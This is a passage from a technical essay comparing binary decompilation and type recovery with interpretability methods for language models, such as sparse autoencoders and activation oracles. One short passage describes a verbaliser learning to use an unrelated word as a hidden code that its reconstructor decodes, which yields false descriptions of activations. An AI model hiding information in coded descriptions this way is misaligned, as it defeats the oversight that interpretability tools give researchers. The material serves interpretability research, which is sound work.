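An SAE also learns from recorded runs, so its latents depend on the chosen dataset. Its closest counterpart in binary analysis is probably Laika, an older tool that searches a copy of a program's memory for values that could be valid addresses. Laika uses these values to estimate where objects begin and end, then groups objects with similar contents. Slowinska and colleagues consider it too imprecise for reverse engineering, partly because it doesn't find individual fields. Howard does better because it records what the program does with its memory.

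An SAE can miss a feature because the dataset contains too few inputs that activate it. The SAE can also go wrong even with plenty of recorded examples, because the activations don't show how later layers use them.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a research post on the small chat model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, shows how much the choice of inputs matters. The researchers trained two SAEs with the same settings on 400 million tokens each, one on web text and the other on chatbot conversations. They used each SAE's latents to reconstruct the "refusal direction", the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 latents to reconstruct it better than the chat SAE did with one.

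The usual quality measures barely revealed the problem. On chat data, the web-text SAE explained 75 per cent of the variance and the chat SAE 81 per cent. The researchers trained only one SAE per condition, and Paulo and Belrose showed that changing the random seed can change many latents. But chance probably doesn't explain the result, because an SAE trained on the base model's activations (from before chat training) on chat data also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the web-text SAE, which was trained on the chat model's own activations.

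A rough calculation shows why frequency matters. If a feature appears in a share p of activations at strength a, and no latent represents it yet, a new latent for it can reduce the average squared error by up to about pa². If the feature appeared in 1 in 1,000 chat tokens but only 1 in 100,000 web tokens, the reduction would be 100 times larger on the chat data. When the dictionary has limited room, training will tend to favour the features whose latents reduce the error most.

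With more data from the same source, an SAE's reconstruction approaches that of a heavily trained SAE sooner than its latents do. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million, but only 2 per cent of latents closely matched the reference's, rising to 29 per cent at 50 million. Some of the mismatch would probably remain with any amount of data. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training made SAEs with different seeds agree more, but Gerasimov and colleagues still found unstable latents when they increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens.

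The dataset can also distort the latents that an SAE does find. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested this on artificial data with known features. The latent for one feature picked up part of another feature's direction when the two tended to occur together, and a negative part of it when they tended to occur apart. There was no mixing when the two were unrelated. This is worse than REWARDS's error on "hello world", where the recorded run made an array look too short but didn't mix it with another variable.

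### Rare features and silent latents

Some latents stop activating during training. Bricken and colleagues regularly searched for these dead latents and reset them to match activations the SAE reconstructed badly. This makes them useful again, but only for features present in the recorded data.

A rare feature's latent can also activate unreliably. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rewrote texts without changing their meaning and checked whether the same latents stayed active. They used TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and called a latent rare if it was active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of activations. As they increased both the dictionary size and k (the number of latents each activation may use), the chance that a rare latent stayed active fell from 65 to 58.5 per cent. For common latents, it fell from 99.8 to 95.6 per cent.

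The main cause was k. Raising it from 32 to 128 reduced the figure for rare latents from 64.5 to 49.7 per cent, while dictionary size made little difference. With a larger k, more latents score close to the cutoff, and a small change in wording can push them below it. Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps the original text's active latents ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase, which raised the figure by 8.8 percentage points.

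Some failures in this test are correct behaviour, since a latent for a particular word should switch off when the paraphrase drops that word. Huang and colleagues excluded latents below 0.5 per cent from these averages because they had too few examples, so we can't tell from this test how reliable the rarest latents are.

### Activations that don't show their use

Suppose two networks are identical up to some layer and different after it. On any input, they produce exactly the same activations at that layer, so an SAE trained there with the same data and seed will learn the same latents for both. But one network may rely on a direction that the other doesn't use. Recording more inputs won't reveal this difference, because the activations at that layer will always match. Bosamiya and colleagues make the same form of argument about two sources that compile to one binary.

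Recorded program runs are less vulnerable because they include the operations the program performed. Howard would have missed the struct containing x and y if the function hadn't used the pointer during the recorded run, but it might have used the pointer in another run. Recording more activations at the same layer never adds evidence about operations.

### Borrowing the remedies

Binary analysts can measure how much code they haven't reached. In wget, for example, 278 of the 576 functions never ran. Researchers can't measure coverage of a network in the same way, because nobody knows how many features it has and most of its weights take part in every run. The nearest equivalent to a branch is a ReLU neuron, which is either active or zero. A researcher could look for inputs that activate every neuron at least once, but that wouldn't cover features spread over many neurons. Covering every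 combination of neurons is impossible, since a layer of 3,072 neurons has 2³⁰⁷² on-off patterns.

Researchers have therefore mostly chosen inputs by topic, for example by training on chat data. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* also describes earlier work in which Bricken and others added synthetic text about bioweapons to the training data. The SAE learned more latents on that subject, and these improved classifiers for detecting it. This approach works only if researchers know in advance which topic they need.

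Ghosh and colleagues tried an automatic alternative, which picks activations as far as possible from those already picked. The resulting latents were easier to describe in words than those from random selection in 79 per cent of comparisons, but reconstruction was generally worse. The method chooses only among activations that the dataset produced, so it can't find a feature that no text in the dataset activates.

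*FaithfulSAE* (2025) instead uses text that the language model itself generated, to keep the SAE from learning quirks of an outside dataset. This text should cover what the model usually writes but could easily miss features that only unusual prompts bring out.

Static evidence is more promising for the problem of unknown uses, because the weights of later layers show which directions those layers read. Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition already combines this evidence with recorded runs. Weights can also help a little with missing inputs, because comparing an early-layer latent with the token embeddings can suggest words that would activate it, even if they never appear in the dataset.

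LOHRE's paired runs have a fairly direct counterpart in activation decomposition. A researcher can guess from the weights what a direction does, change the activation along that direction, and run the remaining layers. Like LOHRE, this intervention doesn't need an input that reaches the right state naturally. But the result is harder to interpret. A program crashes when it uses an integer as an address, while a network produces an output for any activation, even one that no real text could cause. Depth doesn't help either, because every activation passes through the same layers. The researcher therefore has to predict how the output should change before running the test, and a vague prediction will be easy to confirm.

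## Models trained on pairs of source and binary

The language model in LOHRE could propose sensible structs because it had been trained on a lot of code. Other tools learn type recovery directly from examples, which compilers make easy to produce. Researchers compile open-source programs with debug information, record the type of every variable, strip the binaries, and train a model to predict the recorded types from the stripped code. For *Idioms*, Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz built a dataset of 154,301 training functions from public code in much this way. The training part of DIRT, an older dataset, has 738,158 functions.

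A trained model learns what programmers usually write, which is evidence the earlier methods lack. It can therefore choose between two types that fit the same instructions equally well, and it can suggest a name for a struct. TIE's rule that a value used as an address is a pointer holds for any program, whereas learned patterns work well when a new program resembles the training programs, and it may not. Bosamiya and colleagues point to malware as the worst case, since its makers have a reason to write code unlike anything in the training data.

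### From instruction sequences to type definitions

Early models treated instructions like words in a sentence. Zheng and colleagues describe two of them, EKLAVYA and CATI. EKLAVYA passes a function's instructions in order through a recurrent network, which may lose information from the early instructions by the end of a long function. CATI takes only the instructions around each use of a variable as input, on the principle that neighbouring instructions tend to handle similar data. Models of this generation replaced constants with a generic marker, which hid the offsets that show where a struct's fields lie.

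*TYGR* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) turns each function into a graph that shows how the code derives and uses each value, rather than the order of the instructions. It explores both sides of every branch, whether or not a real run could take them, because the graph only needs to show how the code would use the data. A graph neural network then repeatedly updates each node from its neighbours. If the program loads data from an address, for example, that information can pass back through the graph to the variable that held the address. TYGR picks each type from a fixed list of basic and pointer types, and a second model predicts the types of struct members. On 64-bit programs it got 76.6 per cent of types right overall but only 45.2 per cent for structs. It was also less accurate on rare types. In unoptimised programs it was right for 91 per cent of signed 32-bit integers but only 55 per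 cent of signed 16-bit ones, which made up 0.1 per cent of the variables.

A graph of one function misses evidence elsewhere in the program. Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the Edge of Function* that nearly half of all variables pass between functions, so their tool, ByteTR, follows variables across calls. ByteTR also simplifies the types it predicts. For example, it labels a pointer to `FILE`, the C library's struct for an open file, as a pointer to a struct, which is easier to predict but tells an analyst less.

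Chen and colleagues' DIRTY reads decompiled code and picks types from a list of the 48,888 in its training programs, so a correct choice can supply a whole struct, including its field names. But DIRTY can't output a struct that isn't on the list. In one set of lightly optimised programs, Zhu and colleagues found that 20.8 per cent of the variable types were missing from it.

ReSym (Xie et al., 2024) uses fine-tuned language models to write names and types freely, without such a list, and checks them with logical rules. *Practical Type Inference* (Seidel, Thomas and Rieck, 2026) explains that ReSym follows data through the decompiled program to group related variables, then combines the language model's answers to reduce the effect of uncertain ones. The grouping is incomplete because no algorithm can trace every data flow exactly.

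Dramko and colleagues' tool, Idioms, writes a function's source code together with definitions of the structs it uses. They argue that the two depend on each other, since a field access is hard to interpret without the struct's layout, and the layout has to fit the accesses. A single function usually touches only some of a struct's fields, so Idioms also reads the function's callers and callees, then their neighbours, until it reaches its input limit. This context improved the accuracy of the recovered structs by up to 63 per cent.

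The main example in Idioms is a function that looks up an item in a hash table. The original struct has five fields, and Idioms produced all five with the right types and sensible names, such as `size` and `count`. But the decompiled function accesses only three of them, at offsets 0, 8 and 24. Idioms may have inferred the other two from neighbouring functions, or it may have added them because hash tables usually have such fields, and the output would look the same in both cases.

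### XTRIDE's confidence scores

XTRIDE (2026) is much simpler than these neural models, and it reports how likely each answer is to be right. For each use of a variable, it takes the tokens of decompiled code on either side, in windows of several lengths, and looks up which types appeared in the same context in the training programs. A candidate type t gets the score

```
s(t) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ dᵢ
```

where wᵢ is larger for longer windows, fᵢ counts how often the match occurs, and dᵢ is one divided by the number of types seen in that context. A long match that always had the same type in training therefore counts for most.

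The score ranks candidates but is not a probability. To convert it to one, Seidel and colleagues normalise the scores on separate validation programs and record which predictions were correct. They then fit a step function that never decreases, from score to the share of correct answers. If predictions with a certain score were right 70 per cent of the time, XTRIDE reports a confidence of 0.7 for that score. A user can set a minimum, such as 0.9, below which XTRIDE gives no type. Raising the minimum lowered the error rate but left more variables untyped. That can be worthwhile in an automated system, because a decompiler spreads a wrong struct to other functions. But the confidence scores are reliable only while new programs resemble the validation programs.

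### Unseen code and repeated functions

Seidel and colleagues give accuracy separately for test functions that also appear in the training data. STRIDE is the tool that XTRIDE builds on.

| Tool | All test functions | Also in training data | Not in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIRTY | 75.8% | 89.9% | 56.4% |
| STRIDE | 85.1% | 98.5% | 65.5% |
| XTRIDE | 90.2% | 98.3% | 68.7% |

All three do far worse on new functions. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how much of the test a tool has already seen. The columns imply that about 59 per cent of the test variables were in functions STRIDE had seen, compared with 73 per cent for XTRIDE, which trained on four times as many binaries. If XTRIDE's share had also been 59 per cent, its overall accuracy would have been roughly

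```
0.59 × 98.3 + 0.41 × 68.7 ≈ 86
```

So about four of its five points of improvement over STRIDE probably come from the greater overlap. Seidel and colleagues themselves attribute most of the gain to indexing more code.

Bosamiya and colleagues note that ReSym's developers also reported about half the accuracy on functions outside its training set. XTRIDE had trouble even finding the structs in real programs such as wget and grep. Its F1 score was 0.33, a measure that combines the share of reported structs that are real with the share of real structs found. The score rose to 0.81 when Seidel and colleagues used a larger database and added a quarter of the functions from those programs to the training data. They present the higher score as an upper bound for analysts who already have closely related code.

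Test functions end up in the training data because software contains many duplicate functions. Zhu and colleagues examined the dataset behind StateFormer, another learned type predictor, and found that about 90 per cent of its functions were duplicates. The unoptimised part had 337,608 functions, of which only 43,116 were distinct. It included several versions of the same packages and 25 nearly identical builds of one small utility. For DIRT, they cite duplication rates of 52 and 56.9 per cent in different places, and a 65.5 per cent overlap between training and test data.

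A random split does not prevent this. Suppose each function appears eight times in the data and 80 per cent of all functions go into training. The chance that a test function has no copy in the training set is 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. The remedy is to remove duplicates before splitting, as Zhu and colleagues did for TYGR. On their data, StateFormer had an average F1 score of 22.5 per cent and TYGR had 63.3 per cent.

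Duplicates may not explain all of that gap, because researchers also differ over what to count. StateFormer assigns a type to every token in the code, including instructions that touch no data, which gives it many easy correct answers. Li and colleagues drew on the same collection of programs and got the opposite ranking, with StateFormer's precision about 11 points above TYGR's. They say TYGR handles only variables in stack memory.

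Names can also give away answers. *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* (Abualazm, Aboelhassan and Wassal, 2026) tested models that turn compiled code back into Dart, a language for building apps. A task counted as solved if at least one of ten attempts passed its tests. With the original function and parameter names in the prompt, the paper's model solved 42 of 154 tasks. With the names and related cues replaced but the instructions and types kept, it solved 7. A general language model that saw the names and types but no binary solved 36.

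Part of the fall from 42 to seven may have come from the unfamiliar prompts, since the model had trained with names. Another test avoids this problem by keeping the prompt unchanged and giving the model the binary of a different task. The model solved 42 tasks with the wrong binary and 37 with the right one, a difference within chance. The experiment used only one random seed, but it gives no sign that the model needed the binary. The tasks come from a well-known programming benchmark, so the names may have helped the model recall solutions from its training as well as work out what each function should do.

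### One function under 100 sets of names

Bosamiya and colleagues used the linked-list function that TRex had analysed to test how much ReSym depends on names. They replaced the function's identifiers with random ones 100 times for each of the two possible orders of the struct's fields. Renaming doesn't change what a program does, and analysts often give variables temporary names as they work. ReSym takes field offsets as input, so they supplied the correct ones.

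| ReSym's answer | Pointer field first | Integer field first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct type | 32% | 2% |
| Valid C type, but wrong | 38% | 36% |
| No reasonable equivalent in C | 30% | 62% |

An answer in the last row might be a struct that contains two complete copies of itself, which would need infinite memory. TRex found the right layout for both field orders. It works from the machine code, so renaming can't affect it.

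The low scores may be partly unfair to ReSym. Its public code was incomplete, so Bosamiya and colleagues wrote about 500 lines to replace the missing part. They also fixed a fault in the published code, which required the correct types as part of its input. But the replacement code was the same for every renaming, so it doesn't explain why the answer changed with the names. Random names carry no evidence about the struct, so they would not affect a reliable method's answer.

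ReSym's training still has some value. On a set of Unix utilities with automatically generated names, 42 per cent of ReSym's types exactly matched the source, compared with 21 per cent for TRex. But ReSym recovered far fewer of the source types, partly because its variables were hard to match to memory locations. Bosamiya and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with learned models supplying readable names for the types TRex deduces.

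### Training on compiled networks

Nobody can compile a language model from source with debug information, so the closest equivalent is to build a network from a program. Tracr does this by compiling programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, into transformer weights. Such networks can also serve as tests with known answers.

One researcher used Tracr to generate about 550,000 pairs of random programs and compiled networks, then trained a transformer to translate the weights back into code. When the transformer wrote whole programs by itself, 26 per cent matched the original exactly, but 73 per cent computed the same function and 91 per cent ran. Most of the inexact matches did the steps in a different order or used an equivalent operation. An exact match is therefore too strict a standard, as it was for Bosamiya and colleagues' pairs of functions.

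This decompiler probably would not work on ordinary networks. Tracr's weight matrices are mostly zeros arranged in regular patterns, with no superposition, whereas training produces dense matrices without that order. The gap between training examples and target is larger than in software, where the training programs and the unknown binary tend to come from the same few compilers. The decompiler also had roughly 1,000 times as many parameters as the networks it could translate, a ratio that would be infeasible for a large language model.

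Researchers could make the training pairs more realistic by using toy networks that learn known features in superposition. But they would have to choose which features to include, how often each appears and which appear together. A model trained on those networks would learn these choices as its prior, and might find the same kind of structure in a real network whether or not it was there.

### Training models to describe activations

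Researchers do know which text produced each activation, so they have another source of training pairs. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains that the oracle is usually a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question in ordinary words and placeholder tokens where researchers insert the activations.

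*Activation Oracles* (2025) trained such models on about a million examples, with activations from three depths of the network. The models could then answer questions about fine-tuned versions of the network without further training. In one recipe, from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), 37.5 per cent of the examples involve modelling the user, 37.5 per cent recovering the text around the activation, 20 per cent predicting the network's answer, and 5 per cent predicting how its reasoning will continue.

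These labels are a poor substitute for debug information because they record what was in the text or what the network wrote next, but not which directions in the activation carried that information or whether later layers used it.

Natural language autoencoders describe activations without needing questions. In Anthropic's version, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), one language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into an English description, and another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. The description takes the place of the list z in an SAE. Training was unstable at first, so both models start by training on summaries that Claude wrote of the text before each activation. They then train together to make the reconstruction accurate, as *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation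 Explanations* (2026) notes.

A false description can still produce an accurate reconstruction. If the reconstructor learns that the word "harbour" stands for some direction, the verbaliser can use "harbour" as a code for it in texts that have nothing to do with ships. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found signs of this in Pythia 160M. About 48 per cent of the words in the descriptions had a basis in the activation, but only 6 per cent were true of the text. Training Pythia itself to make its activations easier to decode raised the share of true words to 44 per cent. This method may help developers who can choose how to train a model, but it can't explain an existing model because it changes the network.

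### Evidence in the activation or the describer's prior

A description of an activation can be true but give little information about the network. The activation contains a lot of information about the input text, so a describer can recover some of that text and comment on it as any reader would. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this objection text inversion.

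The objection has some support. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder that read activations from 12 consecutive tokens explained about 80 per cent of the variance in the last one. A reconstructor given only the text of those tokens explained 64 per cent. The autoencoder's descriptions also quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. Much of its score could therefore have come from copying, though the paper's other tests suggested that this was not yet a major problem.

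The describer can also answer from its own knowledge. Suppose an activation comes from a sentence about Marie Curie, and someone asks which country Curie was born in. A describer that recognises the name can answer "Poland" even if the network never learned that fact. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests for this by fine-tuning the network on new facts that the describer doesn't know. It finds that describers may fail to answer correctly unless the input text alone is enough to answer the question.

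This is a well-designed test because an activation depends only on the text and the network's weights, so when a describer already has the text, anything else in the activation must come from the weights. If a fact exists only in those weights, the describer can't have gotten it from the text or its own memory.

The results are more favourable for secret words. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* used models that others had fine-tuned to hint at a word, such as "moon" or "ship", without ever saying it. Verbalisers trained on the original models named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. They could not have copied the word, but they might have guessed it from the hints. A fair comparison would give the hints to a language model without access to the activations and count how often it names the word.

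Comparisons between describers can also mislead. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) found that a describer built from the same model as the network it describes usually beat one shared between model families, especially on questions of fact. The paper suggests that small mismatches between the two models' activations hurt the shared describer. But the same-model describer also has the network's knowledge, so its better answers could come from memory.

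Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing the activation. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combined the activations of three words from an analogy and checked whether the resulting description included the fourth. As a control, it also reported results for only those analogies where descriptions of the third word's activation never included the fourth word, so a hit couldn't come from the third word alone.

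The swapped binaries in Abualazm and colleagues' experiment suggest a general check. A researcher could ask the describer the same question twice, once with the right activation and once with an activation from an unrelated text, and compare the probabilities of its answer:

```
gain = log p(answer | question, right activation)
     − log p(answer | question, unrelated activation)
```

If the describer answers "a legal contract" with probability 0.6 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, the activation has made little difference. If the second probability is 0.01, the answer is 60 times as likely with the right activation. This comparison separates the activation's effect from the answers the describer tends to give anyway, but not from text inversion, because the right activation also encodes the right text. Separating it from text inversion requires using the text itself in place of the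 activation in the second case.

The renaming test only partly applies to activation decomposition. Researchers can reword the question or change names in the prompt around the activation, and the answer should stay the same. But they can't freely rename things in the input text, because that would also change the activation.

XTRIDE's confidence scores have the same kind of limit. Researchers could calibrate an oracle on questions about the text, where they know the answers, but they don't know the answers to questions about the network's features. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of published oracles in which about half the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also describes a method of asking an oracle the same question several times and keeping only the answers that agree often enough. This removes some random errors, but an oracle with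 a strong prior may give the same wrong answer every time.

XTRIDE flags cases where it has no answer, but a describer gives no warning when it leaves out information that may still be in the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* compared its verbaliser with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect particular words from the activation. When both found the same share of the words, about 80 per cent of the probe's detections were correct, compared with 44 to 63 per cent of the words in the descriptions.

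## Cases of misplaced boundaries

A decompiler can split one variable into several, merge several into one, hide one inside another, or miss one, and an SAE can make the same mistakes with features. These mistakes can have quite different causes in programs and in networks, so a fix for decompilers carries over to SAEs only if the cause is the same.

An analyst can find the cause of a single wrong output by tracing it back to the instructions or activations behind it, but one case can't show how often the mistake happens. In *Benchmarking Binary Type Inference Techniques in Decompilers*, Soni, Dutcher and colleagues (2025) found that Binary Ninja missed about 69 per cent of the stack variables in unoptimised programs. They traced one omission in detail, but we can't infer from it how many of the others have the same cause.

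### One thing split into several

The C function from Zheng and colleagues fills the two fields of a point, p, through a pointer. Hex-Rays prints those steps as:

```
v7 = &v8;
*(DWORD *)&v8 = 3;
v9 = 4;
```

Here v7 is the pointer, and v8 and v9 are the two fields. Hex-Rays types v8 as a single character, although the program writes a DWORD (four bytes) there. To print the last line, Hex-Rays must have computed that the write 4 bytes past the pointer's address lands in v9. Its output omits that step, which was the evidence that the two belong together.

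Omitting the frame pointer (the base register) can also split a variable, because the code then measures offsets from the stack pointer, rsp, which every push moves:

```
mov  0x10(%rsp),%eax     rsp = 0x1000, so this reads 0x1010
push %rbx                rsp = 0xff8
mov  0x18(%rsp),%ecx     reads 0x1010 again
```

A decompiler can avoid reporting two variables here by tracking how far rsp has moved, but one wrong estimate shifts every later offset. Soni and colleagues had trouble matching variables in optimised programs for this reason, so they told the compiler to keep the frame pointer. Their results therefore don't show how often omitting the frame pointer splits variables in ordinary software.

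In SAEs, splitting happens as the dictionary grows. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that a larger SAE replaces with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Each narrow latent is easy to understand and contains the punctuation direction, but no latent represents punctuation in general, even if the network uses it as a single feature.

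Some splits do little harm. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Both were easy to find, and a researcher may even prefer them separate. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe a worse kind, which they call incoherent splitting, where the boundary between two latents is arbitrary. For example, two latents might each respond to different mathematical terms, with no discernible difference between the two groups of terms. Each latent looks fine by itself, so Kim and colleagues built a tool that shows similar latents side by side. In one pair, from an SAE on Gemma 2 9B, both latents responded to tokens starting with "sta".

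Decompilers and SAEs show the same symptom for different reasons. Hex-Rays didn't use available evidence linking the two struct fields, so a better rule, such as ElWazeer and colleagues' rule for structs, would fix the output. An SAE splits features because using one "comma" latent gives a lower training loss than using a "punctuation" latent and a "comma" latent together. A larger dictionary gives it more opportunities to lower the loss this way. A decompiler has no fixed number of variables to fill, so it has no equivalent pressure to split them.

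Comparing layers offers a closer counterpart to frame-pointer omission. The same information may lie along one direction in an early layer and another in a later layer, and separate SAEs would then list it twice. A decompiler can correct its offsets by adding up the known movements of the stack pointer, but a network has no such simple sum.

### Several things merged into one

A 64-bit x86 processor has only 16 general-purpose registers, so a compiler has to reuse them. TIE's renaming separates the different uses, which works because each write to a register completely replaces the old value.

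Compilers also put two local variables in the same stack slot if the program never needs both at the same time. Debug information lists them separately, but Soni and colleagues count all variables at one offset as a single variable, in both the ground truth and the decompilers' output, because there is no agreed way to tell them apart. Their evaluation therefore doesn't penalize a decompiler for merging them.

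Wide copies, such as the 16-byte one that caused IDA's error in the gzip example, cause a different kind of merge. Compilers use them because one large copy is faster than two small ones, so a wide copy is only weak evidence that the bytes form a single value. An attention head can likewise copy several features from one token to another in one operation, so being copied together doesn't show that they are one feature.

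The best-understood merge in SAEs is feature hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that it happens when an SAE has too few latents for the features and the features are correlated. Suppose an SAE has one latent and there are two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, each with strength 1. Feature f₁ occurs alone in 30 per cent of activations, both occur together in 10 per cent, and f₂ never occurs alone. If the latent reads and writes along the same direction, the squared errors are:

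| Direction of the latent | Error on f₁ | Error on f₁ + f₂ | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.96 f₁ + 0.29 f₂ | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

The pure latent reconstructs f₁ perfectly but does not reconstruct f₂. The mixed latent reconstructs both with slight errors, but its average error is lower, so training selects it. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because f₂ never occurs without f₁ and the mixed latent is active no more often than the pure one.

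When Chanin and colleagues varied how the two features occur together, they saw the same pattern of positive and negative mixing that *Sparse but Wrong* reports. If f₂ could also occur without f₁, a high enough sparsity penalty could prevent the positive mixing but not the negative mixing. An SAE with two latents learned the true features in both cases.

To look for hedging in language models, they trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, added 64 new latents to each, and continued training alongside an unchanged copy. An old latent should lose any part of a feature that now has its own latent. They measured how far the old latents moved along the new latents' directions and subtracted the movement along random directions. The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536.

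In one case, a single added latent came to represent links to CSS files, which control a web page's appearance. The old latent that lost most of this direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link such files. This is good evidence for the proposed cause, because the "rel" latent became purer once the missing feature had its own latent.

Correlation can also make a merged dictionary look better. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial features, stronger correlations raised explained variance but made latents slightly worse at detecting the true features.

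Other latents respond to things with no apparent connection. Kim and colleagues classify these as "noisy activation" and attribute the problem to the SAE rather than to a poor description of the latent. Such latents can be hard to detect. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, on about one token in 10,000. A random sample of test sentences would probably contain neither, so a label that mentioned only Socrates could pass the test. In the SAEs they tested, the latents that accounted for the largest share of total activation were systematically harder to interpret than the rest.

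Register reuse and hedging both result from a shortage, of registers in a processor and of latents in a narrow SAE. Renaming can separate the values in a reused register because the register holds them at different times. It can't separate the features in a hedged latent, which combines two features in one number at the same moment, so the researcher has to train a different dictionary.

### One thing hidden inside another

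Feature absorption happens when one feature always comes with another. Chanin and colleagues use the word "short", which always starts with S. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short", both of length one and perpendicular to each other. We would like one latent for each:

| Word | Activation | L1 cost with separate latents | L1 cost with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
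| "sand" | s | 1 | 1 |
| "short" | s + t | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Absorption reduces the number of active latents on "short" from two to one, in two steps. First, the "short" latent writes a combination of s and t instead of t alone, so it can reconstruct the whole activation by itself. Second, the "starts with S" latent must be inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would contain s twice. It can do this by reading along s − t, which gives 1 for "sand" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". The latent still writes in exactly the right direction, but it now represents "starts with S, except for the word 'short'".

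The diagonal latent in the three-point example gave the same saving, but this case needs no extra latent. Two latents are enough for either solution because the direction t never occurs alone. So an SAE with the right number of latents can still learn the wrong ones. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four features. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature into the latent for the more specific one.

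They then found the "short" case in Gemma 2 2B. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S, but on "short" it did not activate and latent 1085 did. Latent 1085's component along the "starts with S" direction is only about a fifth as large as latent 6510's. But latent 1085 was about five times as strong on "short" as latent 6510 normally is on S-words, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

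The researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short" and removed latents one at a time. Removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. But when they first took the "starts with S" component out of latent 1085, removing the rest of the latent made little difference. The model was therefore using this hidden component to answer.

Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Their measure probably misses some cases, since it counts a word only if the general latent doesn't activate at all and one other latent clearly takes over. It also stops working after layer 17, because attention has moved the first-letter information to another token. But spelling may be unusually prone to absorption, since each letter covers thousands of words. The test doesn't measure how often an SAE would absorb a feature such as deception, where a latent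 with unnoticed exceptions could do more harm.

Absorption differs from a C union, although both involve two things in the same place. In absorption both features are present at once, while a program usually uses only one of a union's readings at a time. Absorption also differs from overlapping fields. When two fields share bytes, a program can read the shared data through either one, but latent 6510 is zero on "short" even though the "starts with S" direction is present.

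A nested struct is a better comparison. Suppose a program defines a person struct and an employee struct whose first field is a person struct. Because nested structs usually leave no trace in the code, a decompiler may print the employee as a flat list of fields. An analyst who searches for every use of the person struct will then miss all the employees, just as a researcher who relies on latent 6510 misses "short". The causes differ, however, because the decompiler has no evidence of the nesting, whereas the SAE's training objective favours the wrong answer even though its data include many S-words other than "short".

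### Things lost altogether

Soni and colleagues traced the omission of a stack variable in `[`, a small Unix utility that tests conditions in scripts. The program calls strcoll, a library function that compares two strings. It writes the result to the stack at rbp − 0x1b0 and reads it back almost immediately. Binary Ninja converts machine code to readable code in several stages. The variable exists in the early stages, but the final output shows only a register.

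Binary Ninja therefore found the variable and later dropped it, probably because the copy looked redundant. Whether such a simplification counts as an error depends on the reader's purpose. A reader who wants to know what the program computes loses little, but Soni and colleagues consider it a fault because someone looking for a way to attack the program needs to know which memory it touches. Hex-Rays simplified Zheng and colleagues' function in a similar way, leaving out the pointer q and printing direct accesses to the array that q pointed to.

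An SAE can miss a feature by never learning a latent for it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, some far more common than others. They trained four SAE designs on these activations, each with 3,200 latents, enough for one per feature. Three designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, found 43 per cent. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, so the missing features were not obvious from the reconstruction.

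A dead latent is a different kind of loss, since it takes up a place in the dictionary but never activates. If the encoder gives a latent a negative value on all the training data, ReLU turns those values into zero. Small changes to the latent's weights then don't affect the output, so ordinary training doesn't change them and the latent stays dead. Zhang and Wang point out that a dictionary with more latents than concepts must have unused or duplicate latents, but this mechanism can produce dead latents in a dictionary of any size, even when real features have no latent.

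Dead latents waste capacity in an SAE. The closest thing in decompiled code would be a declared variable that never appears again, which is untidy but harmless. Resetting dead latents, as Bricken and colleagues did, recovers some of the capacity, and other designs add a loss term that pushes every latent to activate. It isn't clear which designs are most affected. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that comparisons disagree, partly because they use different dictionary sizes and remedies.

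Binary Ninja's omission therefore has little in common with a missing SAE feature, except that both leave something out of the output. An analyst can find the omitted variable in Binary Ninja's earlier stages, but an SAE that never learned a feature has no earlier version that contains it. Part of the feature may remain in the reconstruction error, but the SAE gives it no direction or label.

### Matryoshka SAEs and other repairs

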